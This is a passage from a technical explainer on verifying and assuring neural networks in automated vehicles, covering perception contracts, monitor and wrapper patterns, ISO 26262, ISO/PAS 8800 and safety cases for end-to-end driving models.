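3. They let the estimates be arbitrarily wrong and worked backwards from every unsafe state to find the estimates that lead there.
4. They allowed all the remaining estimates.

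The result is the weakest assumption, the one that rules out no more than necessary. Within the model, the system is safe if the network satisfies this assumption and can reach an unsafe state if the network doesn't.

For example, suppose distance and heading are each divided into three intervals, and the aircraft is on the right side of the taxiway and pointing further right. The only safe command is to turn left. Three of the nine possible estimates produce that command, and the contract permits all three, including one that wrongly places the aircraft near the centre line.

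If errors in distance and heading are independent, TaxiNet's results on 11,108 test images suggest that the network gets both intervals right in this situation only about 31% of the time. Its estimate is safe more often, about 74% of the time, but it still breaks the contract in about a quarter of cases.

The researchers also derived an assumption that refers only to sequences of estimates, since the aircraft doesn't know its true position. This version is stricter because it has to work wherever the aircraft really is. It remained small as the intervals became finer:

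| Distance intervals | States of controller and aircraft | States in the assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 seconds |
| 31 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.4 seconds |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 82 seconds |

None of these figures depends on the number of weights in TaxiNet, so the calculation would be the same for a network a thousand times larger, as long as its output had the same intervals. This is probably the strongest argument for narrow interfaces in a learned system.

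But the calculation proves only the first half of the assume-guarantee rule. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove the second half, that the camera and network satisfy the assumption. They propose using the assumption as a test requirement or checking it with a monitor while the aircraft is moving. They also estimated the probability that TaxiNet would violate the assumption at least once. This probability approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, much as in the 600-frame calculation, but it rises more slowly for a more accurate network.

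Engineers could also derive a contract for an end-to-end network, because the method needs only an output with a defined meaning, such as a steering command. For PilotNet, they could directly derive the rule "steer left when the car is at the right edge and pointing right". With a separate controller, though, engineers can verify the controller by itself and tell whether a wrong command came from perception or control. The method wouldn't work at the boundaries between UniAD's modules, where the 256 numbers in a query have no stated meaning.

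### Replacing the camera with a model

Even if nobody can prove the perception contract, engineers can calculate how likely the system is to fail. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal et al., 2023) replaced TaxiNet and its camera with a table of probabilities taken from the test images. For example, TaxiNet correctly classified the heading in 4,748 of the 7,035 images where the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, so the table gives a 67.5% chance of a correct estimate in that state. A program then took less than a tenth of a second to calculate the chance of leaving the taxiway within 30 steps. When the researchers also accounted for the limited number of test images, they couldn't get beyond four steps within two hours. *ScenicProver* (2025) presents a more general framework for this kind of probabilistic, component-by-component verification.

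The table is reliable only if the test images are independent and conditions don't change. A dirty lens would violate both assumptions, because it could make every estimate worse for the rest of the journey.

Another option is to train a second network to generate camera images from the aircraft's position and a few numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A benchmark in the 2025 competition connects such a generator to a taxiing controller that takes images as input. The combined network has only four inputs, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for the surroundings, so a verifier can check whole ranges of input values.

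*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) applies a similar idea to the full loop of perception, control and motion. The method divides the possible starting states into cells and runs many simulations that need little computation. In the paper's experiments, these simulations found most of the failures. The method then calculates bounds on the states the system could reach from the cells that remain unresolved.

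A proof of this kind covers only the images that the model of perception represents. If the generator can't produce images of snow, the proof doesn't apply to a snowy taxiway. Engineers still have to show by testing that the generated images cover real conditions.

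## What can a developer do when the network stays in one piece?

A carmaker may decide to keep a network like PilotNet whole, perhaps because the split versions drive worse or because labelling every frame with concepts would cost too much. Its engineers can still reduce how much the car's safety depends on the network. They can give it fewer tasks, put ordinary software around it, and argue in writing that these and other measures serve the purpose of the architectural principles.

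### Programming whatever people can specify

Salay and Czarnecki propose a decision gate, MLIN1, at the start of software development. For each safety requirement, the developer assesses whether an ordinary program could acceptably implement it. If so, the developer must write that program instead of using machine learning. The main criterion is whether anyone can specify the requirement completely.

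Their example compares two similar requirements. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" needs machine learning because nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" doesn't, because a program can process radar or laser scanner signals and report anything solid. If one component has both requirements, the developer should consider splitting it and programming the obstacle part.

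A developer can sometimes replace a requirement with a stricter one that is easier to specify. For example, a car that avoids every obstacle also avoids every pedestrian. The substitution fails if the car can avoid only one of two obstacles and has to identify which one is a person. It also makes everyday driving worse, because the car brakes as hard for a cardboard box as for a child. The detector's 10-metre range also limits the car's speed. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² can stop within 10 metres from about 45 km/h, ignoring any delay, so a faster car needs a detector with a longer range.

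For lane keeping, the result depends on how finely the developer divides the requirement. As a single requirement, "keep the car in its lane" passes the gate because it involves recognising lanes, so the developer may train PilotNet. If the developer divides it among the five components of the imaginary lane-keeping program, only the lane detector passes, and programmers have to write the other four. Salay and Czarnecki recommend considering such splits, so PilotNet goes against the purpose of MLIN1 even if its developer can satisfy the wording. However, MLIN1 is only a research proposal and isn't part of ISO 26262.

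### Four patterns for surrounding a network

When developers can't make a learned component rigorous enough, they can "wrap" it in an architecture that tolerates its faults. Salay and Czarnecki describe several ways to do this, using a pedestrian classifier as the example:

| Pattern | Requirement that moves to reviewable software | What the network still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Safety envelope | Avoid every obstacle | Which obstacles are pedestrians, so that the car can plan better |
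| Simplex | Treat any uncertain object under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian | Every case where it is confident |
| Gated architecture | Rule out objects 8 feet or taller | Everything the rule doesn't settle |
| Run-time monitor | Detect violations of the partial specification and switch to a safe state | Every output that satisfies the partial specification |

In a safety envelope, a programmed component runs alongside the network and has sole responsibility for safety. Waymo's separate validation layer has a similar role. Salay and Czarnecki describe the aim as a zero error rate, but the car would achieve this only if its obstacle detector never missed anything, and no real sensor is that reliable.

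In the simplex pattern, a conservative rule takes over when the network has low confidence. Treating everything under 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall as a pedestrian would be absurd as a general policy, because the car would have to act as if any bollard might move into the road. It is tolerable for a few uncertain objects, and less restrictive than treating all uncertain objects as pedestrians. But the pattern is only as good as the confidence measure, because the rule doesn't apply when the network makes a mistake with high confidence. If the network wrongly dismisses one pedestrian in 1,000, and has low confidence in nine out of ten of these cases, the rule catches those nine and one pedestrian in 10,000 is still missed. Salay and Czarnecki also note that one common measure, the distance to the decision boundary, is less reliable for rare inputs.

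In a gated architecture, the program runs first and passes the network only the cases it can't settle. The program could also have a rule that accepts any standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, but it would then have to recognise a leg, which is as hard to specify as a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. Only the height rule can be programmed, and even that has exceptions, such as a worker carrying a ladder upright. The network can't correct the rule's mistakes, because it never classifies the objects that the rule has settled.

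A run-time monitor checks a partial specification while the car is driving. The specification has a precondition for the input I and a postcondition for the network's output F(I):

if I satisfies the precondition, then I and F(I) together must satisfy the postcondition.

If a frame violates the precondition, the network's output is unreliable. If the frame satisfies the precondition but the output violates the postcondition, the network has made an error. Developers can build the monitor to a high ASIL and have it disable the function when either check fails.

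These patterns correspond to methods that Part 6 lists for detecting and handling errors. Salay and Czarnecki find that two of the six detection methods in the 2011 edition, range checks and control flow monitoring, work unchanged for learned components. Plausibility checks, data error detection and external monitoring can check only what the partial specification covers. For the sixth method, diverse design, a developer could train several kinds of network on different data and combine their outputs by vote. This may reduce errors, but a reviewer can read only the voting code.

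### A steering limit for PilotNet

PilotNet's output, u, is the inverse of the turning radius. A monitor that knows the car's speed v can therefore calculate the sideways acceleration:

a = v² × u.

If the lateral acceleration limit is 3 m/s² and the car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the monitor rejects any curvature u above 3/900 per metre, which corresponds to a radius under 300 metres. This check enforces the requirement "never steer violently" outside the network. A programmer can write it in a few lines, an inspector can read it, and a tool can prove it correct.

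The requirement "stay in the lane" has not. Suppose, as before, that a centred car can move 0.85 metres sideways before a wheel touches the line. If PilotNet goes straight on in a bend with a 500-metre radius, u is zero and the monitor has no objection. The car touches the line after

√(2 × 500 × 0.85) ≈ 29 metres,

or about one second. On a straight road, the sharpest turn that the monitor allows takes the car to the line in √(2 × 0.85 / 3) ≈ 0.75 seconds.

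A stricter limit would give the driver more time to react. To allow two seconds on a straight road, the limit has to be 2 × 0.85 / 2² ≈ 0.43 m/s². At 30 metres a second, the car could then follow only bends with a radius of at least 2.1 kilometres, which rules out the 500-metre bend. A carmaker could accept this for a system that works only on nearly straight motorways.

The simplex pattern also works badly for PilotNet, which has no equivalent of the 8-foot rule because no steering command is safe on every road. The fallback would have to be the driver or another system that can find the lane.

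### Monitors that need to see the road

The monitor needs the lane's position to catch the missed bend. The team could add a lane detector, predict the car's path from PilotNet's command and reject any path that crosses a line. The path calculation would be ordinary code, but the lane detector would probably be another learned component. If the detector uses the same camera as PilotNet, glare may cause errors in both. Training the two networks on different data wouldn't help with glare, but a laser scanner or an accurate map might.

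A monitor that can judge every steering command needs a camera, a lane detector and a position estimator, which make up most of a conventional lane-keeping system. Adding a controller would let it steer by itself, so the developer would have to explain what PilotNet adds. One reasonable answer is that the monitor can be simpler than a full system if it is allowed to decline to judge unclear roads and hand control back to the driver.

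False alarms limit how cautious the monitor can be. At 10 frames a second, a monitor that wrongly rejects one frame in 10,000 would switch off the steering about every 17 minutes, and drivers would probably stop using the function. Waiting for three rejections in a row would remove isolated false alarms, but it would delay a genuine alarm by 0.2 seconds, or 6 metres at motorway speed. In a driverless car, switching off the steering isn't a safe response, so the car needs a second system that can at least bring it to a stop in a sensible place.

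### A rationale for PilotNet

The developer still has to deal with the architectural principles, for which Part 6 accepts other methods with a written rationale. Suppose the team puts PilotNet between ordinary camera software and a limiter, adds a monitor, and rates the steering function ASIL D. A draft rationale might look like this:

| Principle and purpose | What the developer could write | Result |
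|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy, so that an assessor can understand one level at a time | "The camera software, PilotNet, the monitor and the limiter are separate components with their own requirements." | Holds around the network, fails inside it |
| Restricted size, so that people and tools can analyse each part | "We trained networks of several sizes and kept the smallest one that met its targets." | Fails |
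| Small interfaces, so that testing is practical | "PilotNet outputs one number. We reject frames that are too dark or too noisy." | Holds for the output, fails for the input |
| Cohesion, so that a component is easy to understand | "Everything in the network serves steering." | Fails |
| Loose coupling, so that earlier evidence survives a change | "Other components use only the steering value. We retest the whole network after each retraining." | Holds for the other components, fails inside the network |

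A developer can argue that the network is the smallest one adequate for its task. This argument has merit because it satisfies the ISO 26262 footnote about balancing size against other considerations, but even that network could be far too large for anyone to review.

Rejecting bad frames narrows the input only slightly, because each remaining frame still contains 39,600 numbers. The cohesion argument fails because it would equally justify writing a lane-keeping program as one tangled file.

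The coupling argument may require a lot of test driving. To show with 95% confidence that the network fails less than once in 10,000 kilometres, the developer has to drive the test car about 30,000 kilometres without a failure, which takes 500 hours at an average of 60 km/h. The developer has to repeat this after every retraining unless an assessor accepts simulated driving instead. The evidence for the limiter remains valid when the network is retrained, which is a benefit of keeping the limiter separate.

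PilotNet does well on the remaining four principles, including scheduling and spatial isolation. It performs the same calculations for every frame, so its running time is easy to predict, and it can run on its own processor.

The failures in the table matter because the rationale still has to show that the architecture meets clause 7.4.3, for example by being comprehensible and modular. The best remaining strategy is to show that the surrounding software keeps the car safe whatever PilotNet does, so that the network has no safety requirement to meet. The steering limit does this for violent steering, but the argument fails for the requirement to stay in the lane. To meet that requirement, the developer needs an attentive driver with enough time to react, or a monitor that can reliably find the lane on its own.

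### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) as a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), a type of document it can publish faster than a full standard. It tailors or extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and extends ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, for performance limits.

ISO says in the introduction to the PAS that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on how to make its risk acceptably low. The PAS therefore concentrates on principles for building an assurance argument for each project. It deals mainly with machine learning but, according to ISO, doesn't focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

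In standards of this kind, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026), in *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, a master's thesis, count 49 requirements in the PAS, all in clauses 7 to 15. The parts that matter most for a monolithic network have this status:

| Part | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 6.1 | How ISO 26262 applies to the development of AI systems | No requirements, by that count |
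| Clause 6.3 | How the layers of ISO 26262, the PAS and a general AI standard match up | No requirements, by that count |
| Clause 10.3 | Choosing AI technologies and safety measures | Requirements |
| Clause 10.5 and Annex G | Architectural and development measures | Examples and information |
| Annex C | Gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning | Information |
| Annex F | Identifying software units in systems based on neural networks | Information |

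Clause 6.3 is necessary because the documents divide systems differently. ISO 26262 has software components and units. The PAS has an "encompassing system", such as the car's driving platform, which contains an AI system made of AI components. An AI component may be a trained model or contain one. PilotNet would be an AI component, and it would form an AI system together with the code that prepares its images. Annex F addresses what counts as a unit in a neural network, but it is informative, so a developer doesn't have to adopt its answer.

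Richard Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, restates the requirements in a worked example for BSI, the British standards body. According to Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, the requirements for AI system design include the following:

- The developer shall justify that the chosen AI technology can fulfil the safety requirements.
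- The developer shall allocate those requirements to AI components.
- The developer shall define sufficient measures to fulfil the requirements and to reduce the risk from the components' errors. The measures may be architectural, part of the development process, or both.
- An argument shall support the effectiveness of these measures.
- The developer shall analyse the safety of the system's outputs and, "where reasonably practicable", of its architectural elements.

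None of these requires small components, strong cohesion or loose coupling. Since the measures may come entirely from the development process, a developer could in principle keep one large network and rely on better data and testing. The measures also include nothing like MLIN1, so the developer has to show that machine learning can do the job but not that it is necessary. Under a later requirement, the integration plan must set out how developers combine AI components hierarchically, but a system with a single network has almost nothing to combine.

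The PAS doesn't replace Part 6 for the ordinary software. Hawkins also lists a requirement to fulfil ISO 26262 to address random hardware faults and "classic systematic faults". PilotNet's inference code, the limiter and the programmed part of the monitor would therefore still have to meet Part 6's rules on structure.

### BSI's stop-sign example

Hawkins applies the PAS to a network that finds traffic signs in camera images, and concentrates on stop signs. The work starts with the number of stop signs that the car may miss per 1,000 miles. From this and the car's braking distance, the engineers derive three safety requirements for the network:

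1. It detects a stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of frames where the sign is within 80 metres.
2. When there is no stop sign, it avoids reporting one in more than 99% of frames.
3. It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These figures allow many wrong frames. A car at 50 km/h covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds, so at 10 frames a second it would record 58 frames and could miss the sign in about three. About every ten seconds, it could also report a stop sign that isn't there. The rest of the system has to compensate for these errors by combining several frames with data from other sources. This can work if the errors are scattered, but a branch in front of a sign could hide it in most of the 58 frames.

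Part 6 has no such allowance for software. Salay and Czarnecki conclude from its unit-testing rules that every failure on a test set is serious and needs careful assessment, because programmers can eliminate software errors for known inputs. The use case instead sets an acceptable error rate, which is more realistic for a learned component.

Hawkins then converts the three requirements into one target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its reports are correct and how well its boxes fit the signs. A network that misses more signs can keep the same score by making fewer false reports. Hawkins therefore requires engineers to justify that meeting the target satisfies all three original requirements.

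The network has to reach 0.90 in all the listed conditions:

| Condition | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | 4 |
| Fog | 4 |
| Glare angle | 4 |
| Ambient light | 3 |
| How much of the sign is hidden | 3 |
| Damage to the sign | 3 |

Together, these levels make 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Under the data requirements, the data set must include samples of every viable combination. The original data set has about 52,000 images in 43 classes, but one image of each class in each combination would take 74,304. Some combinations may be impossible, and the engineers merge the rarest classes and generate synthetic rain, fog and glare. Even so, many combinations would probably have very few images, and some would have none without the synthetic ones.

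The chosen network is a YOLO ("you only look once") detector, which finds and classifies objects in one pass. Hawkins treats it as one component and doesn't assess the cohesion or coupling inside it. People who weren't involved in development assemble the verification data, which include difficult cases such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. The network keeps a score of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. If it had failed, the engineers could have improved the data or the design, or asked for a weaker requirement, such as one that covers driving only up to a certain level of fog.

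This is the closest published precedent for treating a whole network as one component under the PAS, although it covers only part of that document. It doesn't transfer easily to PilotNet. A tester can check a reported stop sign against a label, but many steering commands may be acceptable for the same frame. The team would have to define success over a stretch of driving, for example by the distance from the lane centre. PilotNet also controls the steering directly, with no later step that combines its output with other evidence.

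Perhaps few companies follow the PAS yet. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed 12 industry professionals in a first round and six in a second, and found that companies did not formally apply it, although some individuals knew it. They suggest that companies hesitate because the requirements will probably change. The sample was small, mostly Swedish in the first round, and included many people with no practical experience of the PAS.

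### The third edition of ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is also due to change. The certification company UL Solutions wrote in January 2024 that preparation for the third edition had begun the previous autumn and that publication was unlikely before 2027. According to UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the new edition will tailor Part 6 to machine learning, extend an annex on configuring it, and add guidelines for handling training data. It will also have to align with ISO/PAS 8800.

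UL doesn't say what will happen to the architectural principles, so a developer can't assume that the new edition will exempt networks from them. The forecast is also older than the published PAS, and the committee may have changed its plans since.

UL also expects more attention to systems that keep operating after a fault. This would affect the monitors described above, because switching off a faulty network is not enough if the car must keep driving.

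### Safety arguments for end-to-end driving

Even a complete set of Part 6 documents may not be enough for an automated vehicle. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which covers automated vehicles in general, finds that developers can no longer make the case for safety just by collecting the documents that standards require; they also need a structured argument. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) describes that argument as a separate document that shows how each piece of evidence helps to remove unreasonable risk. A rationale for PilotNet's architecture would be one piece of such a case.

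A developer can divide the safety argument for a conventional system by component. An end-to-end network needs a different approach, and *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) divides the argument by situation and instruction.

Their example is SimLingo, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that drives in a simulator called CARLA. It takes camera images and written instructions, and produces driving actions and a commentary. An instruction can be dangerous, for example if a passenger tells the car to reverse while someone is standing behind it. Yu and colleagues build the argument as follows:

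1. They list five functions, such as reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions.
2. They list nine driving situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing.
3. They work out what could go wrong if a function fails in each situation, and rate the risk as in ISO 26262. They add "safe events", which describe what should happen when an instruction is safe.
4. They use two templates to turn the results into claims. One covers rejecting dangerous instructions and the other accepting safe ones.
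5. They divide each claim until evidence about the system can support it directly.

This gives a reviewer a hierarchy they can read without looking inside the network. Testers could support a claim such as "SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions when reversing" by giving the car many dangerous instructions while it reverses in the simulator.

However, only the argument is hierarchical, and the same network has to satisfy every claim in it. Retraining the network to handle reversing better could make its overtaking worse, so testers would have to recheck all the situations. The situations are also very broad. "Vehicle at an intersection" covers both an empty crossroads at noon and a crowded one at night, and a sample of tests may miss the combination that fails. One of the five functions, processing camera information properly, contains the entire perception problem.

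Yu and colleagues present this as an initial approach and plan to add arguments about ambiguous instructions, uncertainty and conflicting sensor information. The top claim, that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, applies only in the CARLA simulator, where the other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. A carmaker would need separate evidence that CARLA represents real roads well enough before using the same argument for a car.
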